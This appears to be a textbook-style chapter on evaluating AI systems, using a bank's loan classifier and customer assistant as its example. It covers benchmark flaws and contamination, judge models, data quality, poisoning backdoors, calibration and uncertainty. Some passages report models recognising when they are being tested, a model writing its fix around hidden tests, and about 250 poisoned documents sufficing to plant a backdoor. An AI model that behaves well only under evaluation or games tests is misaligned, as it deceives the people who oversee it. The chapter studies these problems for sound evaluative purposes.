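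A benchmark also needs *construct validity*, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A test of "reasoning" made of mathematical word problems also tests reading and arithmetic, so a model may fail it for lack of either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and found that only about one in six used statistical methods to compare models. It recommends that designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, analyse the errors and explain why the score supports their claim. For the bank, this means asking which questions produced a supplier's "92% on financial reasoning". If they came from accountancy exams, they may have little to do with helping customers who have misread their loan agreements.

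These are old complaints. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Fernandez-Llorca (2025) reviews about 100 studies from ten years that criticise benchmarks, and partly blames commercial competition for the top score. Wrong answer keys add noise even to famous tests, as EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) illustrates. Still, few people in the field want to give benchmarks up. Moritz Hardt, a researcher profiled in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), thinks they are broken but fixable. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* is one attempt to fix them, by working out which abilities each question tests.

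### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent failure involves SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that experts had already cleaned up once. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers quoted their scores on it at nearly every major model release.

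By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the slowdown was due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most of the flawed problems had tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one, the hidden tests looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. Other tests covered more than the bug report asked for. One report described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

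The audit looked for flaws only in problems chosen for being hard, so the 59.4% applies only to those. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Even so, 16% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, recorded on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If all 82 were impossible, a model could not legitimately score above about 84%, and the leading models were close to that.

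OpenAI also found *contamination*, meaning that models had been trained on test problems or their solutions, which defeats the purpose of a held-out test. The first clue was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some problems or fixes. Gemini reproduced one fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code.

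Bad tests make models look worse than they are, while contamination makes them look better, particularly on badly specified problems where remembering the original fix is the easiest way to pass. Nobody can confidently separate the two effects, so it is hard to know what a rise from 75% to 81% meant. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had a competitive interest, since its models competed on this benchmark and Anthropic's had led for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI's evidence includes contamination in its own model and examples that outsiders can check. Epoch AI, which doesn't develop models for sale, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

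OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which automated agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% to be broken and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. In one task, the instructions specified a single space where the hidden test required two. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This was possible because some tests were so weak that they accepted incomplete fixes.

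Even a correct test may check too little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a software project) to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had already adopted. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, unlike a human programmer, and the newest model dated from 2025. In a similar comparison, *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) found that 221 of 644 AI repairs that passed the functional tests broke reviewers' requirements that the models had been given.

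The bug reports in benchmarks are also untypical, which is another case of distribution shift. Lee (2026), in *RealSWE*, found that 88% of real requests to coding systems contain little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of benchmark problems. Lee's experiment resembles a metamorphic test, because it keeps each task and its correct solution fixed and varies only the request. Realistic requests lowered success by 6.4 percentage points on average and sometimes changed which model ranked first. Leaving out the desired behaviour mattered much more than casual wording, which had little effect.

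Several people have proposed ways to prevent a repeat. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has begun to review the quality of other people's benchmarks. Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark's result for any model whose measured contamination reached 0.40, though a much lower level could easily reverse the order of two close competitors. A simpler defence for the bank is to write its own questions about its own loans and never publish them, provided its supplier does not train on what customers send.

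### Models as judges

Testers can't check most of the assistant's replies by running them, as they can with code. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often give another LLM the question and a set of criteria and ask it to grade the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng et al., 2023), an early study of this practice, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons with a clear preference, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. It also found that judge models tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. When the order of two answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. Newer judges are probably better, but asking twice with the order reversed is still an easy precaution.

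The judge's agreement with human graders also doesn't show that it is correct, since they may both like a fluent reply that quotes the wrong fee. The bank should therefore give the judge its fee table and have staff mark a sample of the same replies.

That sample also lets the bank correct the score. Suppose 90% of the assistant's replies are good, and the judge rejects 5% of good replies and accepts 10% of bad ones. The judge will pass 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% of replies. From that pass rate, the bank can calculate the true share of good replies as (86.5 − 10) ÷ (100 − 5 − 10), or 90%. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the remaining replies as on the sample. If the bank later switches to an assistant with a chattier style, it should measure those rates again.

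### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a classifier, which processes a test case exactly as it would a real one, an LLM may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as a neatly worded puzzle or a customer with an oddly convenient problem, and respond differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. More recent models may well match the human score.

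A model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in it, and a difference in behaviour is harder to show than recognition. The concern is greatest for tests of conduct, such as whether the assistant would mislead a customer to make a sale. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass, just as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the laboratory. In tests of ability, recognition can help the model guess what the examiner wants. In the `edit_only` case that OpenAI published, GPT-5.2's reasoning included "Hidden tests will check new behavior", and the model wrote its fix accordingly.

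Testers can make their questions more realistic, for instance by reusing real customers' messages with the personal details removed. They can also compare test results with a sample of replies from actual use. Neither method proves that a model behaves the same way in tests as in actual use, but a large difference would be a good reason for distrust.

### How much a passed test establishes

Suppose the bank writes 400 questions typical of its customers and the assistant answers 360 correctly, or 90%. Another 400 questions would have given a slightly different result. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, here from about 87% to 93%. If the bank repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such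 intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

A test set can be large overall but still include few cases of the people or errors that matter most. The classifier's accuracy is measured on 10,000 cases, so its confidence interval extends only about 0.6 percentage points either side. Its recall is measured on the 1,000 defaulters, which gives an interval of 57% to 63%. For group B, which has 360 defaulters, the recall interval widens to between 55% and 65%.

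Sampling error also limits comparisons. Suppose a rival assistant gets 368 of the same 400 questions right, or 92%. The useful evidence is in the questions that only one of them gets right. If there are 20 of these and the rival gets 14 of them right, two equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so the bank would have little reason to switch.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, not for a wrong fee in the answer key, a biased judge, contamination, or customers who ask different things next year. A flawed benchmark with a million questions would give a very precise score that meant very little. A pass also applies only to the version tested, so the bank has to run its questions again if the supplier updates the model behind the assistant.

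Within those limits, one reproducible failure proves that a fault exists, and 360 correct answers out of 400 are strong evidence that the assistant does better than 80% on questions of that kind. Tests are much less able to rule out rare, serious errors. If none of the 400 replies contained a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 50,000 customer questions a month, that rate would mean about 370 serious errors. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the bank would need to test about 30,000 typical questions without a serious error.

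## Data quality

The bank trains and tests its classifier on loan records, so an error in the records can make the model worse and also keep the tests from revealing the problem. Adel and colleagues divide data checking into two questions: "is it the right data?" and "is the data right?" For a bank that lends to students, an error-free file of farm loans fails the first check. A file on the right students may still fail the second because half their incomes are missing.

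### From faulty records to a faulty model

A fault can arise before data collection begins, when someone decides what to measure. The bank wants to know who will fail to repay, but its label may mean only that a borrower missed three payments within two years. Someone who missed three payments while in hospital and later repaid everything counts as a defaulter, and the classifier learns to flag similar borrowers. The label is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives the example of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, which use re-arrest as a proxy. Re-arrest also depends on where the police patrol. A held-out test doesn't expose a bad proxy, because the test labels use it too.

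The people in the records may also differ from the people the model will score. If few past borrowers were self-employed, the records contain little evidence about self-employed applicants. Developers sometimes compensate by *oversampling*, or repeating the records of a rare group, but the copies add no new information. Oversampling defaulters until they make up half the training records also makes the classifier overstate everyone's chance of default, unless developers correct the scores afterwards.

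Wrong labels do the most harm when they are consistently wrong, because a model can learn a consistent mistake. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people labelled as defaulters in the bank's test were late payers whom the clerk had recorded as defaulters. Suppose also that the classifier was trained on that clerk's records and flagged 40 of the 50. Correcting the labels turns those 40 successes into false alarms, which lowers precision from 50% to about 47%, but accuracy only falls from 90% to 89.7%.

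Duplicate records give some borrowers extra weight in training. They can also put one copy of a record in the training set and another in the test set, where the model may classify it correctly only because it memorized the first copy. If 500 of the 10,000 test cases were such copies and the classifier got them all right, an overall accuracy of 90% would mean an accuracy of 89.5% on the rest.

Records can also become outdated. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) scores timeliness as (1 − age ÷ shelf life)^*s*, or zero once a value is older than its shelf life. A year-old income figure with a shelf life of two years scores 0.5 if *s* is 1 and 0.25 if *s* is 2. Experts choose both the shelf life and *s*, so the score is partly subjective.

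Some people corrupt data deliberately. An applicant who overstates her income spoils one record, which hardly affects the classifier. LLM developers are more exposed, because they train on text that anyone can publish.

### The applicants the bank turned down

The loan records have one gap that cannot be filled, because the bank never observed whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because someone's decision determines which cases get a label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical diagnosis, hiring and child welfare.

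Suppose 12,500 people applied for the loans in the bank's test and loan officers rejected 2,500 of them. Of the 10,000 who got loans, 1,000 defaulted. The default rate for everyone who applied could have been anywhere from 8%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 28%, if none would have.

A classifier trained on these records therefore estimates a different probability from the one the bank wants, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out. The bank wants P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of default for a person with recorded facts *X*, but the records give P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the probability for a person with those facts whom an officer approved.

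The default rate among approved loan applicants can differ greatly from the rate that would result if everyone were approved. Suppose 200 applicants had a court judgment against them for debt, and loan officers approved only the 20 whose employers vouched for them by phone, but nobody wrote this down. If one of the 20 defaulted, the data show a default rate of 5% for borrowers with court judgments, half the average. A classifier trained on these data may then treat a court judgment as a good sign and, if it decides alone, approve the people the officers had reason to refuse.

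Lenders have tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which assigns labels to rejected applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to label rejected ones and then retrains it. This did better than earlier methods on real credit data. But a model that treats court judgments as a sign of low risk would label rejected applicants who have them as safe, and would then be retrained on that mistake. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) finds that a little correction can improve predictions considerably, but too much makes them worse.

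*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed for an exact answer. Among people with the same recorded facts, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The employers' phone calls violate the first assumption, and a blanket ban on lending to people under 21 would violate the second. Without such assumptions, the bank may only be able to calculate a range, such as 8% to 28%.

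*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between loan officers to recover some of the missing outcomes. An applicant whom one officer rejected might have got a loan from another, so the lenient officers' files include outcomes for some of the kinds of applicants that stricter officers reject. They include none for people whom every officer rejects. Trial loans could provide those outcomes for future applicants, but the bank will never know the outcomes for the original 2,500.

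### Label errors in well-known test sets

Labels are often wrong even in the test sets that researchers use to rank models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten popular sets of images, text and audio for such errors. A model predicted the label of each item without having trained on that item. The study used these predictions to estimate how often labellers confused one category with another, and flagged the least plausible labels. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label, which was the case for about half of the items checked.

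The average label error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of 50 million doodles. ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%. These figures include only errors that the method flagged. Experts who examined unflagged ImageNet photographs found fault with 16% of them. That would put the total near 20%, though in over half of these cases the photograph fitted two labels.

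Correcting the wrong labels in the ImageNet test set hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images. On those images, the large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the labellers' habitual mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if correctable errors made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

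The reversal is probably exaggerated. Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to find the ImageNet errors, so the corrected labels are those where people preferred that model's prediction to the original label. This favours models similar to the ResNet-50.

Audits of LLM benchmarks have found error rates at least as high. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, contained errors, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked. Very hard tests can have even more errors because few people can check them. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists. The test's creators ran their own review and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. Errors on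 this scale matter little when a model scores 40%, but they can change which of two models ranks higher when both score above 90%.

### How faults compound in practice

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa who build AI for uses such as health care, lending and conservation. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one *data cascade*, a series of harmful effects that starts with a data problem and surfaces later, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

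The most common cause of data cascades, reported by 54.7% of respondents, was messy real-world conditions. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed on images with specks of dust. The second was a lack of expertise in the subject (43.4%). One team in India predicted where poachers would strike, and learned that its data lacked most past attacks only after patrollers objected. Conflicting incentives (32.1%) and poor documentation between organisations (20.8%) came next. Some cascades took two or three years to appear.

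The interviewees were recruited partly through personal contacts and described their own projects from memory, so 92% is not an estimate for AI projects in general. The mechanism is plausible, though. If a bank branch enters monthly incomes instead of annual ones, its applicants look poor and the bank rejects them. The bank never sees them repay, so the next round of training data contains nothing to reveal the error.

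### Measuring and documenting data

The international standard ISO/IEC 5259-2, which ISO (2024) published in November of that year, names 23 characteristics of data quality for machine learning. They include these five:

| Characteristic | What it concerns | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether required values are present | 9,400 of 10,000 records include an income |
| Accuracy | Whether values are true | The recorded income is what the person earned |
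| Consistency | Whether values contradict one another | No 30-year-old has worked for 25 years |
| Currentness | Whether values are of the right age | Incomes date from the year of the application |
| Representativeness | Whether the data resemble the population | The records cover everyone who applies |

Most of the measures are ratios, such as the 94% for the incomes above. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone uses them, because the standard does not specify how to calculate them. To measure accuracy, for example, you count the accurate values, but the standard does not explain how to tell whether a value is accurate.

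Researchers built software that learns what good values look like from clean data. To test it, they replaced half the values in several columns of a hospital dataset with others from the same column. A check against known values barely detected the change, because each replacement was a valid entry. A check that used an LLM to judge values in context caught most of the replacements, but it is too slow and expensive for large tables. In another experiment, they corrupted half the cells in the affected columns of a set of patient records. Before the corruption, a classifier had an 88% chance of ranking a patient who fell above one who didn't. Afterwards, the chance was 78%, and several quality scores had also dropped. The classifier was trained on clean records, so the experiment measures the harm from bad inputs, not from bad training data.

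If completeness only counts gaps in existing records, the bank's loan file could score 100% without containing any rejected applicants. Representativeness concerns whether the data includes such people, but according to Jung and colleagues, no program can calculate it because it needs expert judgement. The EU's AI Act still requires representative data for high-risk systems. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) notes that the Act broadens completeness from filled-in records to coverage of populations.

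A *datasheet* can record some of what a score leaves out. Gebru and colleagues proposed this document in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), modelling it on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), datasheets fill part of the gap left by older quality standards, which weren't written with training data in mind. A datasheet for the loan file should state that it covers approved applicants only. This wouldn't recover the missing outcomes, but it would warn developers not to treat the file as a sample of all applicants.

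### Training text for language models

LLM developers face the same faults on a far larger scale. FineWeb, a public collection of web text released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 375,000 years to finish it, so even the developers can inspect only samples.

Programs do most of the cleaning. Simple *filters* discard pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, and small classifiers score the rest for quality. For FineWeb, an LLM graded a sample of pages for educational value, and a classifier trained to imitate those grades selected 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on this selection did better on tests of knowledge. Filters can also create sampling faults. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the C4 collection, whose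 makers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. This removed 42% of the documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in white American English.

*Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies, usually by looking for long runs of shared words. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in the C4 dataset. Removing duplicates saves training time and makes a model less likely to reproduce its training text.

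Developers also decide how much of each source to use. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, Wikipedia made up about 0.6% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 3% of those used in training, so the training run went through Wikipedia about three times and left out most of the web pages. To choose a mixture, developers can train a small model on each of several candidates and compare the results. The best mixture is unlikely to be the same for a model that writes code as for one that explains loans.

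### Poisoned documents

*Data poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data. It can give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of four sizes, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

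The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor. Still, the result undermines the idea that a huge dataset is safe because it dilutes whatever an attacker adds. Ordinary tests offer little protection, since the bank's 400 questions would almost certainly not include the trigger.

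### Training on machine-written text

More and more text on the web comes from LLMs, so new models train partly on the output of older ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits, a degradation they called *model collapse*.

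Rare facts are the first to be lost when training data is sampled. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

Critics reply that nobody trains models this way. Even in the original study, keeping 10% of the human-written text in each generation greatly reduced the damage. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that errors stopped building up when each generation's text was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) defended a weaker version of the worry by showing that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even a small fixed share of machine-written text can stop additional data from improving a model.

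Developers also train on machine-written text deliberately, often keeping only solutions that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. The check adds information that the older model did not reliably have. Models have continued to improve under this practice, so a general collapse looks unlikely. The more realistic danger is that models lose rare material, particularly where nobody checks the text. If the bank repeatedly retrained its assistant on the assistant's own replies, answers about unusual cases, such as a borrower who dies mid-loan, would probably deteriorate first.

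## Uncertainty

The bank's classifier scores every applicant, including people quite unlike the bank's past borrowers. Suppose it gives a delivery driver and a self-employed diver the same 30% chance of default. The records contain 400 borrowers much like the driver, of whom 120 defaulted, but only three like the diver. The diver's score is therefore little better than a guess, but a loan officer who sees only the two scores can't tell.

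### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty about the driver is *aleatoric*, meaning that it comes from chance. Of two drivers with identical files, one may lose his job, and more files on drivers would not show which. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data reduce it. It is small for the driver, because 120 defaults among 400 borrowers put the true rate between about 26% and 34% at 95% confidence, but large for the diver, because data on only three borrowers are compatible with almost any default rate.

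The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the bank records. Files on more drivers wouldn't help predict the job loss, but a new question about the employer's finances might.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several classifiers on different random samples of the records and compare their scores. If the driver's scores range from 28% to 32% and the diver's from 8% to 55%, the bank has a good reason to pass the diver's application to a person. The method fails where all the samples lack the same kind of record. None of the samples includes the applicants the bank rejected, so the classifiers may agree about such people and all be wrong.

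### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every *p*. To measure departures from this, a tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*:

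ECE = Σ (bin size ÷ total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A classifier that gave every applicant a 10% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated on the bank's test, where 10% defaulted, but it couldn't tell one applicant from another. The measured calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin can cancel out.

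*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave neural networks a reputation for overconfidence. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 categories. The old network's confidence was close to its accuracy. The new network was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Larger networks, and those trained with a weaker penalty on large parameters, tended to be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest a plausible cause, though they don't claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident about them.

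Their remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities by a single number chosen on held-out cases. With two possible answers, dividing by 2 turns a confidence of 90% into 75%, which matches the accuracy of the first hundred predictions above. It also turns 60% into 55%, which is too low for the second hundred, but the calibration error still falls from 0.075 to about 0.025. Accuracy stays the same because the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

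*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) retested these claims on later image classifiers and found that some of the newest designs were more accurate and better calibrated. The overconfidence finding is therefore best read as applying to the networks of 2017. Distribution shift remains a problem for all of them. If a recession doubles the default rate, applicants with a score of 10% will default about 20% of the time, even if the bank calibrated the scores carefully beforehand.

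### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes the standard procedure. For example, a bank that uses a small classifier to sort customers' messages into complaints, questions and fraud reports might accept a 10% error rate, meaning that the set can omit the correct category for up to 10% of messages.

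1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a message badly, such as one minus the probability the classifier gives that label.
2. Compute the score of the *true* label for each of 999 held-out messages.
3. Sort these scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off. (With *n* messages and error rate *α*, it is number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.)
4. For a new message, output every label that scores at or below the cut-off.

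If the cut-off is 0.7, every label with a probability of at least 30% goes into the set. If the classifier assigns a message probabilities of 55% for complaint, 35% for question and 10% for fraud report, the set is {complaint, question}. If it assigns 92% to complaint, the set contains only that label.

The proof assumes that the new message comes from the same source as the 999 old ones. The score of its true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest. When it is, at most 899 of the old scores are smaller, so it can't exceed the cut-off and the set includes the true label. Ties can only raise the chance that the set includes it.

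The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but a bad classifier produces large sets, and the bank learns nothing from a set that contains all three labels.

The 90% is also an average over cases. Since 90% of the bank's past applicants repaid their loans, giving every applicant the set {will repay} would reach 90% while being wrong about every defaulter. The bank can prevent this by running the procedure separately on defaulters. Cresswell notes that the guarantee can fall short for particular groups of people in the same way. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples too, and with any particular 999 messages the long-run rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. The proof no longer applies if new cases stop resembling the old ones, whether because of a recession or because someone deliberately alters messages.

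### Confidence in a meaning

The classifier gives each label a probability. An LLM gives one to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of that exact wording, not the model's confidence in what the sentence means. Suppose the assistant gives 30% to "The fee is £200", 30% to "You'd pay £200", 20% to "It costs £200" and 20% to "The fee is £250". No sentence has more than 30%, but the three with a £200 fee add up to 80%. Long sentences also get low probabilities however certain their content, since twenty tokens at 90% each multiply to about 12%.

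*Semantic entropy* measures how much a language model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times and group answers that imply each other, as judged by a language model. The entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. If ten answers about a fee all give £200, the entropy is 0. If five give £200, three give £250 and two say there is no fee, it is about 1.03. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. For entropy over exact wordings, the figure was 69%.

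The method detects answers that vary from one attempt to the next, so it can miss errors that the assistant repeats. If the assistant learned last year's fee from an old web page, it may give the same wrong figure ten times and receive the best possible score, 0. Ten attempts also take about ten times as much computation as one.

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to text. The method splits each reply into separate claims and scores the model's confidence in each. For each reply that people have already checked, it finds the lowest confidence cut-off that would remove every false claim. Ranking these cut-offs, as in the message example, gives one that leaves a new reply free of false claims at the chosen rate. Mohri and Hashimoto reached rates of 80–90% while keeping most of the text. The bank's staff would need to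 check several hundred replies to typical customers, and the method could still reduce an answer to "Your loan has a fee."

### Stated confidence

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

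Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but their evidence is the tie at 0.103, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The gap between good and bad models is much more convincing. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

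A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on the method of asking, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The bank could therefore paste the assistant's draft into a new conversation, as if a customer had written it, and ask how likely it is to be correct.

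Customers rarely ask for a probability, so they have only the wording to go by. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedges carry some information, but a customer who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled. Of 471 answers to ambiguous questions that left out something essential, only 5.7% mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. A customer who asks "What's the early repayment fee?" at a bank with three kinds of loan may well get the fee for the wrong loan.

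### What post-training does to calibration

Base LLMs, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. When base models answered directly, this share closely matched their accuracy, even in models with under a billion parameters.

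One explanation is that training tends to remove mismatches between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time would predict its training text better if it moved some probability away from its most likely answer. To make that adjustment, the model must in effect be able to predict its own answer before it starts writing, which is difficult when it has to reason first. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up far less than 100% of the sampled answers.

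Training on human preferences does not correct inaccurate probabilities, because it rewards answers that people like. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model. The base version and one trained on sample conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a third, trained on both sample conversations and preferences, was clearly not.

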